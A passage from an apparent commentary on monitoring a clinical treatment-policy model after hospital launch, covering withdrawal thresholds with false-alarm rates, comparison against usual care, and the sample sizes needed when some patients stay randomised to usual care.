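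Zhao proposes that important changes should trigger a review, a return to the previous system or a new prospective evaluation, but sets no thresholds. The hospital should set its own before launch. In the dosing example, it could withdraw the policy if ten or more of the first 50 patients died. If survival were really 90%, as predicted, the hospital would withdraw the policy by mistake 2.5% of the time. At the true rate of 74%, it would withdraw the policy 87% of the time, after about four extra deaths. Checking repeatedly would increase the risk of a false alarm, so a rule for continuous monitoring needs stricter limits.

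The hospital has to compare survival with what current care would achieve as well as with the prediction, and a shortfall from either has to be a trigger. In the vasopressor example, survival among the first 1,000 patients would be 70% instead of the predicted 82%, but after enough retraining that gap would disappear while the harm remained. Survival before launch is a starting point for estimating what current care would achieve, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other changes in care, or a general trend, can distort before-and-after comparisons.

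The hospital could make a better comparison by continuing to assign some patients to usual care at random after launch. Their records would also show how patients do on treatments the policy no longer gives, and would avoid the old confounding if the hospital randomised some of those treatments too. But detecting a difference takes longer when the usual-care group is small. With 10% of patients in usual care, the hospital would need about 9,600 patients in total for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point loss in the vasopressor example, compared with about 3,600 if it split them equally.
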